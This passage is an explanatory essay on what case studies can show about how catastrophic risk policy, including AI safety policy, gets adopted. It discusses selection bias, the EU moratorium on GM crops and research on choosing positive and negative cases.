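# What Case Studies Can and Cannot Show About How Catastrophic Risk Policy Gets Passed

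## Routes, cases and outcomes

Catastrophic risk policy is any law, treaty, regulation or public programme that aims to make a very large disaster less likely or less deadly. Such disasters include nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, the loss of the ozone layer, and an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers cannot control. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone. People who want more of this policy can organise protests, talk quietly to officials, or try to get a bill through a legislature, usually with little money and, some of them believe, little time. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on treaties, so campaigners, funders and researchers study past campaigns to learn which approach works best.

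### Terms

A route is a way of trying to get a policy adopted. The outside route is protest and public pressure, including boycotts, open letters and press work. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Michael Trazzi spent a week in 2025 on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices to protest against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The inside route is insider bargaining, which involves private briefings, drafting and negotiation with or within government. For example, a think-tank adviser might persuade a ministry to change two paragraphs of a draft strategy. A legislative campaign tries to pass a particular bill, which needs sponsors, votes and a signature. Supporters of AI regulation in California lost with one bill in 2024 and won with another in 2025. Legislative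 campaigns usually use both outside and inside methods, so the routes overlap.

A case study is a close examination of one episode, such as the campaign that led the British Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807. The population of cases is every episode that a claim ought to cover, including those that nobody has studied. If the claim is that protest gets dangerous technologies restricted, the population includes small protests that changed nothing. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some fact been different, for example that Parliament would have banned the slave trade by 1820 even if no abolitionist had campaigned. Nobody can observe whether a counterfactual is true, so one can only give reasons for believing it.

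### The usual argument

Most arguments from past campaigns to present strategy take four steps:

1. A policy passed.
2. Campaigners were using a certain route at the time.
3. That route helped the policy to pass.
4. The same route will help to pass another policy.

Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that AI campaigners should take hope from the British abolitionists, who changed the public's mind quickly about an institution with deep roots in the economy. But according to the article, the ban on the slave trade came twenty years after the abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. That is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. The abolitionists also lobbied lawmakers while they built popular support, so someone who favors the inside route could cite the case as support too.

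Each step has its own weakness. The claim that a policy passed is usually the safest of the four, but an author who chooses cases because a policy passed is selecting on the outcome and will miss the campaigns that took the same route and failed. Adding more technologies to the comparison does not help if the author chose those for their successes too. Failed campaigns are also hard to find, because few people write their histories.

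Any claim that campaigners used a certain route depends on which records survive. Newspapers photograph marches, but a private briefing may leave only a diary entry, and much of the inside work on recent AI policy went on for years almost unseen by the public.

The claim that the route helped is the hardest to support, because it depends on what would have happened without the route. If two causes were each enough to bring the policy about (overdetermination), removing either one would have changed nothing. To test the claim, researchers compare a bill that failed with a similar one that passed, estimate a campaign's effect from accidents such as rain on the day of a protest, or test rival explanations against the detailed steps of a single case. Even if they show that the route helped, expecting it to work again assumes that the new risk resembles the old one in the respects that mattered.

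### Who argues this way

Groups that disagree about strategy share this form of argument. PauseAI, an international federation of volunteer groups, wants a treaty to halt development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. Its organisers favour public pressure because they think politicians who already accept the danger will not act unless voters ask them to. They draw on the American civil rights movement for ways to build a constituency. They concede that states restrained human cloning without a mass movement, but argue that restraining AI requires one because the incentives to continue developing it are much stronger.

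ControlAI, which briefs legislators, diagnoses the problem differently. It thinks most of the people who could act have never had the risk explained to them. Its staff seek meetings with members of parliament and ask them to sign a public statement. In Canada, one staff member assembled a cross-party group of signatories, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Supporters of the method cite that sequence as a sign that it works, which is the four-step argument applied to a hearing instead of a law.

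Groups that advise ministries face governments whose interest comes and goes. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone describes the swing from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to the Paris summit in early 2025, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends working on three things at once: better arguments for the cause, proposals that reduce AI risk while serving goals ministers already hold, and blueprints to use when an incident revives their interest. The blueprints make sense only if shocks make new policy possible and a proposal that is ready is then more likely to pass. That belief about how past policies passed needs the same kind of evidence as the belief that protest works.

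Transformer credits the inside route with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The same article calls these successes fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act. An author who finished a case study of the executive order in 2024 would have recorded a success, but a year later would have had to add that it did not last, even though the evidence about how the order came about had not changed.

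### Four kinds of outcome

The outcome is the result that a study tries to explain, and "the policy passed" can refer to at least four different results. Adoption, the simplest, is whether a government or parliament approved the measure. Strictness is how much the measure demands. A law that makes a company publish a safety plan and a law that forbids the company from training a model would both count as AI safety laws, but a campaigner might regard the first as a defeat. Enforcement is whether anyone makes people comply, and for how long. Reduced risk is whether the disaster became less likely. This is the reason for wanting the policy, but it is also the hardest result to observe, because rare disasters usually don't happen whether or not the policy works.

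A law's strictness, enforcement and effects can vary independently. A strict law may go unenforced, a mild one may change an industry's habits, and a well-enforced one may push a dangerous activity into another country. Explaining why a law was adopted therefore doesn't explain how well it was enforced or what effect it had.

Influence is the difference a campaign made to an outcome, so a campaign can get what it wanted without having any influence. If a minister has already decided to cancel a project, for example, people demonstrating against it will get the outcome they want without having affected the decision.

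Some people claim that a campaign can also influence policy even if it fails by its own standards. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and later declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, credits the roadblocks with a large rise in public attention to insulation. Transformer reports that more moderate groups then gained ground and real policy changes followed. Whether the campaign contributed to those changes depends on what the moderate groups would have achieved without the roadblocks.

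### Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops

All of these distinctions matter for the case of genetically modified (GM) crops, which campaigners for a pause in AI development have studied closely. A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered directly, such as maize that makes its own insecticide. In the late 1990s GM crops were new and profitable, and powerful companies backed them. Europe still stopped approving them, though no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. The parallel appeals to people who hope to slow AI before a disaster occurs.

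The change came fast. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, the same month the mad cow disease crisis broke, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines the following February. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Activists blocked ships, tore up trial fields and leafleted supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large retailers followed within about a year. Meanwhile, several national governments banned crops that the EU had already approved.

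Approvals then stopped across the EU. A Canadian government chronology, *Dispute Settlement*, dates the last authorisation before the halt to October 1998 or earlier. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would suspend new authorisations until the EU adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Six other governments called for a thoroughly precautionary approach.

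No institution ever enacted the EU's halt on biotech approvals. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the EU replied that no moratorium existed, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the US trade representative's office (USTR). The WTO panel disagreed, finding a general moratorium in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications before it. The case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, explains that the panel called the moratorium "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it; five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through their actions and failures to act. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006) reports that the Commission still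 maintained that there had never been a ban on safe GM products and that it had approved more than thirty for food and feed. A researcher searching the statute book would not find this policy, although it is the main outcome in the case.

Its length is also open to argument. The panel's dates give four years and two months, but they end in August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and approvals had not yet resumed. The first new approval came on 19 May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a sweet corn called Bt11. Counting from October 1998, the gap was about five years and seven months. Even then the governments had not agreed. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004), which reproduces the official announcement, gives the vote of ministers that April as six for, six against and three abstaining.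 The deadlock left the decision to the Commission. Of the five governments behind the 1999 declaration, Italy voted in favour and the other four voted against.

The halt applied to new approvals and left existing ones in force, so much continued as before during those years. By January 2004 the EU had approved 18 GM organisms for various uses under its rules on environmental release, according to Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004). Europeans had been importing Bt11 grain since 1998 and using it in animal feed, maize oil, snacks and soft drinks. The 2004 decision concerned the use of the same maize as a vegetable.

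Spanish farmers also kept growing MON810, a GM maize that the EU had approved in April 1998. It is still the only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU, according to *Spain* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Farmers could also grow a GM potato from 2010 until it lost its authorisation. The French food safety agency's *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (Anses, 2026) puts the MON810 area for 2024 at 70,317 hectares, with 906 in Portugal and the rest in Spain.

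Imports are a much larger exception. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015) reports that the EU imported 18.5 million tonnes of soymeal and 13.5 million tonnes of soybeans in 2013, enough to cover more than 60 percent of its needs for plant protein. About nine-tenths came from Brazil, Argentina, the United States and Paraguay, where GM varieties covered around 90 percent of the soybean area. Europe's pigs and chickens therefore ate large amounts of GM feed, although its farmers grew almost no GM crops. European shops also sold very little GM food, and the Commission suggested that labelling and the supply of non-GM alternatives might be reasons. Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* reported that Syngenta, which won the 2004 approval for sweet corn, chose not to sell it in Europe.

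Someone who wants a pause in AI development has good reason to count this as a success on adoption and strictness, at least for cultivation. Small groups of activists faced a rich industry and, without marches of tens of thousands of people, saw a halt within about three years that lasted for four or five. A pause of that length in frontier AI would be very valuable even if it later ended. The effect on farming also outlasted the halt. In 2013, by the European Commission's count, EU farmers grew almost 150,000 hectares of GM maize, out of 175 million hectares of GM crops worldwide.

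The case becomes much weaker if the outcome is reduced risk. The European Commission stated in 2015 that yearly monitoring of the authorised products had found no harm to the environment, and that new research had not changed its food safety authority's conclusion that they were safe. If that is right, there was little danger for the halt to remove. The case could still be a useful guide to getting a restriction adopted, but it could not show how to make a catastrophe less likely. Even if the crops had been dangerous to grow, Europe would have kept the hazard out of its own fields while paying farmers in Brazil and Argentina to take it on through the soybean trade. A European ban on training advanced AI would have the same gap if European firms kept buying access to models from abroad.

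The ministers who made the 1999 declaration would have used another measure, whether the EU got stricter rules. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to withhold approvals until the EU could agree on a more rigorous system. On that reading, ending the moratorium in 2004 was part of the plan. The EU did adopt stricter rules, and producers must now label food and feed that contains GM material, except for traces below 0.9 percent. An activist who wanted GM products out of Europe for good would see the end of the moratorium as a defeat, because the new system let approvals start again. By April 2015 the EU had authorised 58 GM organisms for food and feed, and the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) reports one new authorisation and three renewals in a single day.

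National bans followed a stranger course, and they show how far adoption and enforcement can differ. By early 2004, member states had invoked an emergency clause in the rules on environmental release nine times against approved GM products. The EU's scientific committees found in every case that the government had no new evidence to justify overturning the approval, and the Commission told the governments to lift their bans. By 2006 the WTO panel had also faulted the national bans it reviewed. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that a member state could forbid cultivation on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without claiming any new danger. Anses counts nineteen states that obtained an exclusion from the area where farmers may grow MON810.

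EU rules on genetically modified plants are still changing. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament adopted looser rules for plants that breeders alter with newer methods such as gene editing, according to the Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be treated much like ordinary crops, while those with more extensive changes stay under the old GM law, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026). Whether the 1990s campaign succeeded therefore depends on when we judge it as well as how we define success.

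A reader who has fixed both still has to ask how much influence the protests had. The favourable account of the case attributes the outcome partly to protest, but also to the food scares, the Green and other sympathetic parties in several governments, and a system in which each state could set its own rules and a handful could obstruct the rest. On the same account, the supermarket campaigns strengthened a turn towards stricter policy that had begun with the national bans of 1997. Anyone who says that the activists won has to argue that, without their ship blockades and leaflets, these governments would have kept approving GM crops even during a panic over beef.

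## Choosing cases because they succeeded

Campaigners study European opposition to GM crops because governments stopped approving the crops. If approvals had continued through 1999, few people would now study the ship blockades for lessons. Choosing cases by their outcome can mislead even a researcher who gets every fact about them right.

### A hundred invented campaigns

Suppose 100 campaigns have tried to get a dangerous technology restricted. Eighty held protests and twenty worked only in private. One in ten campaigns in each group succeeded.

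| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| No protest | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Protest made no difference here. Eight of the ten successful campaigns used it, and so did 72 of the 90 that failed, which is 80 percent of each group. Someone who studies only the successes could truthfully write that 80 percent of successful campaigns used protest, and many readers would take that as advice to protest.

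A study of successes can even make the less effective route look better. Suppose four of the twenty private campaigns had succeeded instead of two. Private campaigns would then have been twice as likely to succeed as protest campaigns, but eight of the twelve successes would still have involved protest.

A campaigner needs to know how often campaigns that protest succeed, but the researcher has only found how many of the successful ones protested. The answer depends on how many of the failed campaigns also protested. Finding out doesn't require a close study of all ninety failures, since even a rough count of how many campaigns use protest would show that 80 percent is typical.

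### Labour repression and economic growth

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested how much this matters in practice. Many scholars of development believed that repressing labour helped poor countries grow. Their evidence came mostly from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments tightly controlled workers. The link was plausible, for example because weak unions kept labour cheap for exporters and reassured foreign investors. But slow-growing countries might have repressed labour just as much.

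To find out, Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4, using the US State Department's reports on human rights:

- **1:** Unions organised freely and could take part in politics, and strikes were legal and fairly common. India, Jamaica and Venezuela scored 1.
- **2:** Unions were free but strikes were restricted or rare, or violence limited workers' rights without ending strikes. Examples were Colombia, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.
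- **3:** Unions had ties to the government or the dominant party, the state regulated strikes heavily, and violence was moderate at most. South Korea and Brazil belonged here, and so did Pakistan.
- **4:** Unions were illegal or wholly under official control, strikes were severely restricted or absent, or violence against workers was very severe. Syria, Benin and the Chile of 1973 to 1979 scored 4.

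She then compared the scores with World Bank figures for growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. The sample covered Taiwan and every developing country with World Bank data, except communist states, rich oil exporters, countries with fewer than a million people and those that had spent over a third of the period in civil war.

The claim looked right in East Asia but not more widely. Among seven East Asian countries, a straight-line relation with repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth (an r-squared of 0.56). Across developing countries generally it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Some scholars had meant the claim only for countries that had already industrialised to some degree, so Geddes also tested it on those at least as advanced as South Korea, where the figure was 1%.

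Geddes distinguishes two errors. One is treating a trait shared by all the chosen cases as a cause of their success, as scholars did with the five fast-growing countries. The other is assuming that a real pattern within the chosen group holds everywhere, as a specialist on East Asia might have done with the 0.56.

That specialist would have come close to selecting countries for their growth without meaning to, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year over the period, against 2.2 percent in Latin America, 1.4 percent in South Asia and 1.0 percent in Africa. Similarly, a researcher who picks famous campaigns, or ones with a published history, may end up mostly with successes without ever considering the outcome.

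Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take the warning seriously but doubt this example of it. The argument about labour also covered poorer countries industrialising for export. Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines seem to be missing from the "more advanced" group, although they helped to produce the close fit in East Asia. Chile and Argentina count heavily against the claim, but Collier and Mahoney think that strong labour movements there contributed to economic crises, and that repression followed. They expect that restoring the three Asian countries and reinterpreting the South American ones would show repression and growth going together after all. Geddes had already conceded that such a simple test could not refute the claim. Whether repression speeds growth therefore remains open, but studying only the five fast growers could not have settled it.

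Collier and Mahoney also point out that the East Asian result runs in an unexpected direction, because keeping only the cases with high outcomes should usually make a real relation look weaker. In their invented example, regions with a stronger civic life have better governments. Each extra point of civic life goes with 0.77 points of government performance across all the regions, but only 0.18 among the best performers.

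A large, well-run protest campaign might win without much luck. A small one usually gets onto a list of successes only if something else helped a lot, such as a food scare in the same month. On that list the small protests will look nearly as effective as the large ones, and a researcher might conclude that size hardly matters. The GM campaign may be an example, since approvals stopped without huge marches, during a panic over beef. A list of successes can therefore exaggerate the value of whatever all the winners had in common and hide the value of things, such as size, that some of them had more of than others.

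A study's end date can also mislead. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the rate had fallen to 10 percent from 33 percent in 1959, and suggested that rival groups would learn to stop pushing prices up. Inflation soon rose again. Geddes treats this as selecting on the outcome. Collier and Mahoney call it a serious risk of error but not a bias, and they note that Hirschman had allowed for the opposite result in a sentence Geddes left out when she quoted him. Anyone who writes the history of a policy while it is still in force runs the same risk.

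### Protest against six technologies

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked for precedents for restraining AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued in a book that general-purpose technologies such as electricity eventually spread, and that even slowing AI down was not a real option. Harrison replied that electricity is a poor comparison, because individual inventors developed it without huge companies or an arms race behind them.

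Harrison instead looked for technologies that resembled AI in two respects. One was what drove their development, including who was building them and how much profit, strategic advantage and public benefit they promised. The other was why people wanted to stop them, for instance whether opponents feared a catastrophe and whether some event had already demonstrated the danger. Harrison also required that protest, which included open letters and public advocacy as well as demonstrations, "might have been influential" in restraining the technology. Six technologies met these criteria.

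| Technology | Main results counted | Other causes mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | Suspension of Harvard's SCoPEx test in Sweden; cancellation of the SPICE experiment | For SPICE, a conflict of interest over a patent |
| Nuclear weapons | Disarmament in Kazakhstan; the end of Sweden's weapons programme; President Reagan's turn to arms control | American diplomacy and money in Kazakhstan; cost and doubtful military value in Sweden |
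| Fossil fuels | More ambitious British climate targets in 2019 | None |
| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out, complete in 2023 | The Fukushima accident of 2011 |
| CFCs (chemicals that destroy ozone) | American bans in the late 1970s; a stricter ozone treaty in 1990 | Scientists advising the US government; the manufacturer DuPont's interest in selling substitutes |
| GM crops | Europe's halt to new approvals | Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep |

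Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, or two to five according to the summary, and gave a rough percentage for the influence of protest in each. Harrison warns that important facts may be missing, asks experts for corrections, and discloses having taken part in AI protests.

The short research time is less of a problem than the requirement that protest might have mattered. This requirement limited the cases to those where a technology was restricted and protest plausibly contributed, so it is unsurprising that protest was found to have helped restrain technologies. More research time would have improved the account of each case, but it would not have added any campaigns that failed.

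Harrison also lists some cases that did not make the cut:

- The Boeing 2707 was a supersonic airliner that lost its government funding in 1971. More than thirty groups had lobbied Congress against it, but technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more.
- Operation Popeye was an American military programme to lengthen the monsoon over North Vietnamese supply routes. It ended two days after a journalist exposed it, and Harrison found no record of large protests.
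- Operation Ploughshare was an American project to put nuclear explosions to civilian use. The government gave it up mainly because it was expensive, commercially unpromising and no longer of much geopolitical use.
- Western governments cancelled 61 automated decision systems between 2011 and 2020, including programs that looked for fraud. Protest was key to many of the cancellations.

Harrison left out the government algorithms because the wish for a more efficient bureaucracy is unlike the forces behind AI. That is defensible, since one can judge the difference without knowing how any project ended. The other three technologies were left out at least partly because protest seemed to have mattered little. But all three were stopped or abandoned, so they belong in any count of how restraint comes about. With them included, protest plausibly made a difference in six of nine technologies instead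 of six of six, and the list would still contain no cases where restraint failed.

Successes can also be missing from the list. A commenter, EcologyInterventions, suggested that when protesters win, people later assume the technology was doomed anyway, and Harrison agreed this was a good point. The Boeing 2707 might be an example. The list could therefore understate how much protest has achieved and still overstate how reliably it works.

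Several of Harrison's general lessons still hold, because they claim only that something is possible, and one sound case is enough to show that. Sweden was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up the programme in 1968, so strategic value does not always decide whether a technology goes ahead. Nor does commercial value, since powerful biotechnology companies were unable to get new GM crops approved in Europe for years. That case also refutes the claim that nobody has ever slowed a profitable technology. The press gave heavy coverage to the SCoPEx test, although the plan was only a dry run that would have released no particles, so campaigners can evidently make a remote and uncertain danger vivid.

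Harrison's conclusion that activists can overwhelm corporate interests depends on activists having caused the defeat. One case would be enough to establish that protest can shape international agreements, but likewise only if protest influenced the agreement. Harrison is unsure whether the boycotts of CFC products had that influence, and DuPont had its own reasons to support a treaty.

This evidence doesn't support the lessons about what usually helps. Harrison argues that inside and outside routes complement each other, because experts advised governments while the public mobilised both in Kazakhstan and over CFCs. This argument has the same flaw as the one about the five fast-growing countries, since experts and the public may have been just as active together in places where nothing changed.

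A similar problem applies to "warning shots", the events that demonstrate a technology's danger. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after Fukushima, but France has since invested more in its reactors. Estimating how much a warning shot raises the odds of a restriction requires a list of warning shots that includes the ones people soon forgot, because even well-documented successes can't show how often a route to passing policy works.

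### What successes can test

Successes are the right cases to study when testing whether a condition is necessary for an outcome. Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, distinguishes a necessary condition, without which an outcome cannot happen, from a sufficient condition, which always brings the outcome about. To test whether protest is necessary for a restriction, a researcher collects restrictions and looks for any that came about without protest. Failed protests are irrelevant to this test, because a condition can be necessary without guaranteeing the outcome. They do matter for testing whether protest is sufficient, which requires collecting protests and looking for any that failed.

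Dion thinks critics of the labour studies overlooked this. One scholar Geddes criticised had called a quiet labour force indispensable to growth, and another had written that repression was historically necessary in Brazil. If they meant that no country grows fast without repressing labour, fast-growing countries were the place to look for exceptions.

The same reasoning makes Harrison's cases more informative. Europe stopped approving GM crops even though they had not caused a disaster. As Harrison observes, this counts against any general rule that governments restrict a technology only after it causes a disaster, a rule someone might apply to AI.

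But the six cases cannot test whether protest is necessary, because Harrison included only cases that had protest. The cases Harrison excluded are more useful. Public mobilisation was not the main reason Ploughshare ended, and Popeye ended without any large protest on record, although press exposure may have been essential. PauseAI's organisers already concede that human cloning is an exception. They could still be right about AI, where the incentives are stronger, but very few past cases could test that narrower claim.

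Passing such a test can also mean little. In the invented table, 80 percent of campaigns used protest, and it had no effect. If a researcher drew six successes at random from a large population like that one, all six would include protest about 26 percent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power), and the researcher might wrongly conclude that protest was necessary. Even if protest were necessary, a campaigner would learn only that campaigns without it fail, and the chance of success with it could still be one in a hundred.

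#### Evidence from inside a case

Another defence is that good case studies don't depend on comparing campaigns. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in an open letter against the SCoPEx test. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold. Harrison infers from the timing that the letter was probably the key reason, which doesn't depend on how other open letters fared.

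Dates can also be evidence against a campaign's influence. The organisers of SPICE postponed their experiment on 26 September 2011, and the best-known open letter against it came out later that day. The letter cannot have caused the postponement, though the organisers postponed partly because they expected opposition. Researchers who use process tracing look for this kind of evidence at each step.

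Collier and Mahoney value such evidence but deny that it removes selection bias. Even when it teaches a researcher a great deal about the chosen cases, it doesn't make them typical. If detailed records proved that the Saami letter stopped the test, we would know only that an open letter once stopped a university experiment, not whether most open letters achieve anything. Collier and Mahoney add that close study of extreme cases tends to turn up unusual combinations of causes, which a researcher may then mistake for a general explanation.

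They defend studies of successes on other grounds. A factor that is missing from some successes cannot be necessary, so such studies can rule out explanations. They are also useful for producing new ideas, especially where little is known about how an outcome comes about. A researcher can also reason about what would have happened without the supposed cause, which partly makes up for having no failures to compare. Geddes agrees that studies of successes are good for finding possible causes, but denies that they can test the theories they suggest.

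#### Comparing the odds

Most claims about routes are about probability. Campaigners think protest makes success more likely, but few think it is necessary or always works. In *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), Sekhon uses another of Geddes's examples to explain how to test a claim about probability.

The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military pressure. Geddes tested this on Latin American countries that had the independent landowners and self-governing villages that the theory also requires. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and also lost territory or suffered an invasion. Seven of these defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years. The exception was Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.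 Geddes concluded that the evidence cast doubt on the theory.

Sekhon asked whether revolution was more common after a defeat than at other times. After a defeat, the rate was one in eight. For comparison, Sekhon divided the years with neither a defeat nor a revolution into twenty-year blocks. The two revolutions without a defeat then gave a rate of about one in 18 on a cautious count, and one in 34 when all the countries were included. If Skocpol's claim is that defeat makes revolution more likely, these figures give it some support.

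The fact that most protests fail isn't enough reason to dismiss protest, because the alternatives may fail more often. If protest worked one time in eight and private lobbying one time in thirty-four, protest would be the better choice.

The comparison is fragile, though. Bolivia's revolution came 17 years after its defeat, so a 15-year limit would reduce the rate after a defeat to zero. Sekhon also says it is unclear how to judge whether the difference is more than chance. The difference may also arise because weak states are more likely both to be attacked and to have a revolution. Similarly, groups may protest mainly where the public already agrees with them, which would give protests a high success rate even if they changed nothing. Still, Sekhon accepts the criticism of Skocpol's method, and nobody could have worked out either rate from the three great revolutions alone.

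Collier and Mahoney object that the Latin American cases should not count. Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. An advocate of AI protest could likewise reply that failed protests against motorways are irrelevant. Such a limit can be reasonable, since different causes may operate in different settings, but it is much more convincing if the researcher sets it before learning which campaigns won.

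### Testing the rules for choosing cases

In *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research* (2019), Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer used simulations to compare eleven rules for choosing cases. They generated populations of cases in which the outcome depended on a cause of interest, a background factor and random noise. They set the true effect of the cause at 1, so they could measure how far the estimates produced under each rule were from the truth.

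Each rule picked two cases from a population. The estimate of the effect was the difference between their outcomes divided by the difference in the cause. Plümper and colleagues repeated this over 1,000 random samples for each setting and calculated the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical distance from the truth that gives extra weight to large misses. These are the results for six of the rules, with 100 cases to choose from:

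| How the rule picked the two cases | Error (true effect = 1) |
|---|---|
| At random | 17.35 |
| Outcomes as different as possible | 12.79 |
| Background as similar as possible | 6.93 |
| Outcome and cause both as different as possible | 2.05 |
| Cause as different as possible | 0.41 |
| Cause as different and background as similar as possible | 0.36 |

The rules at the top have huge errors because they often pick two cases with nearly the same amount of the cause, and dividing by a difference close to zero can give almost any answer. Their errors also vary widely between runs for the same reason. With populations of 60 cases, for example, choosing by outcome gave an error of 55.53 and choosing at random gave 6.01. The good rules had errors below 0.6 at every population size. Adding information about the outcome to a good rule made it worse.

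None of the eleven rules picks two successes. The one that uses only the outcome picks the cases whose outcomes differ most, so it would tend to pair a major success with a major failure. The simulations therefore do not measure the error in a list like Harrison's. If two cases were equally complete successes, the formula would give an effect of zero, whatever the true effect was.

To apply the best rule to campaigns, a researcher would choose two that faced similar industries, governments and public moods but differed in how much they used protest, with one relying on it heavily and the other hardly using it. Only then would the researcher look at what each achieved. This would require knowing a good deal about many campaigns before choosing. The effort is worthwhile because the error of the best simple rule fell from 0.52 with 20 cases to choose from to 0.36 with 100.

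Even good rules were unreliable under some conditions. When the cause and the background factor were closely correlated, the best simple rule's error roughly doubled. This could easily happen with campaigns, for example if groups protest mostly under sympathetic governments. When the cause varied so little that it explained only a small part of the outcome, the error rose to about 1.3, larger than the effect the researcher was trying to measure.

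The error of the better rules also roughly doubled when the outcome was yes or no. Plümper and colleagues advise researchers to measure an outcome by degree when they can, rather than reduce it to two values. Whether a policy passed is a yes-or-no outcome, while a law's strictness or the length of a halt can vary.

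## Finding the campaigns that failed

To learn how often a route works, a researcher needs to include the campaigns that tried it and failed. A negative case is useful only if the outcome could have occurred. For example, we can learn nothing about campaigning from the lack of restrictions on genetically modified crops in 1950, because nobody had made any yet.

### Which failures count

In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) proposed the rule that researchers should choose negative cases only where the outcome was possible. Neither the United States in 1900 nor Canada in 1890 had a social revolution, but few people who study revolutions would use either as a negative case.

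Including cases where success was impossible can distort a result. In the invented table of 100 campaigns, 8 of 80 protest campaigns and 2 of 20 private ones succeeded, a rate of 10 percent for each. Suppose a researcher adds 100 places where nobody protested and there was nothing to restrict, because no company there had the technology. The success rate without protest falls to 2 in 120, and protest now seems to make success six times as likely. If the researcher instead adds 80 failed protests in towns with no power over the technology, the success rate for protest falls to 5 percent.

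In practice, researchers judge whether an outcome was possible by looking for its supposed causes. If a theory holds that protest and food scares lead to restrictions, only countries that had at least one of these and restricted nothing count as relevant negative cases. But this uses the theory to choose the evidence used to test it. If the theory is wrong and restriction was possible in countries with neither, leaving them out raises the success rate among countries without protest and makes protest look less useful than it is. An advocate of protest could also explain away any defeat by saying that the government would never have given in.

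*Appendix F*, a note on choosing negative cases for a study of state intervention, deals with a related problem. One of the causes in that study, economic nationalism, is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much of it makes intervention possible. The appendix tries the median and then the average as a cut-off, but each excludes only a handful of cases. It then draws four negative cases at random from those where intervention had looked most likely. This keeps the most useful part of the principle, studying failures that closely resembled successes. The appendix also argues that irrelevant cases are fairly harmless because they only make a real relation look weaker. That holds for the 80 hopeless protests above, but the 100 places without the technology made the relation look stronger.

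Failures can also be used to check an explanation of a success. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, accepts that a researcher can trace how a cause worked without studying any failures. But if the same steps also took place where the outcome did not occur, they cannot have been enough to produce it. Nina Tannenwald, who studied the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons, therefore also examined the decision to bomb Japan in 1945. Some people objected then too, but moral arguments had less influence than in later decisions not to use the bomb. Theda Skocpol checked her theory of revolution in a similar way. Japan in the 1860s had a political crisis like France's before 1789 but no powerful landed class to resist reform, and no revolution followed.

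Mikkelsen adds that the causes of failure may differ from the causes of success. A bill might pass because a minister championed it, while a similar bill fails because an election interrupts the session. Someone who has studied only successful bills would not know to look for such interruptions.

Researchers can avoid the circularity more easily if they choose cases by a criterion independent of the theory. A permit application, a lobbying report or a bill's introduction shows that a decision was pending, whatever the researcher believes about protest.

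### Samples drawn without looking at results

The sociologist Doug McAdam had long complained that his field relied on case studies of major movements. His *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes how he and Hilary Boudet instead studied 20 American communities where developers had proposed large energy projects between 2006 and 2011. They chose communities where the federal government considered the project risky enough to require a formal environmental review, so they could make their selection without knowing whether anyone had objected.

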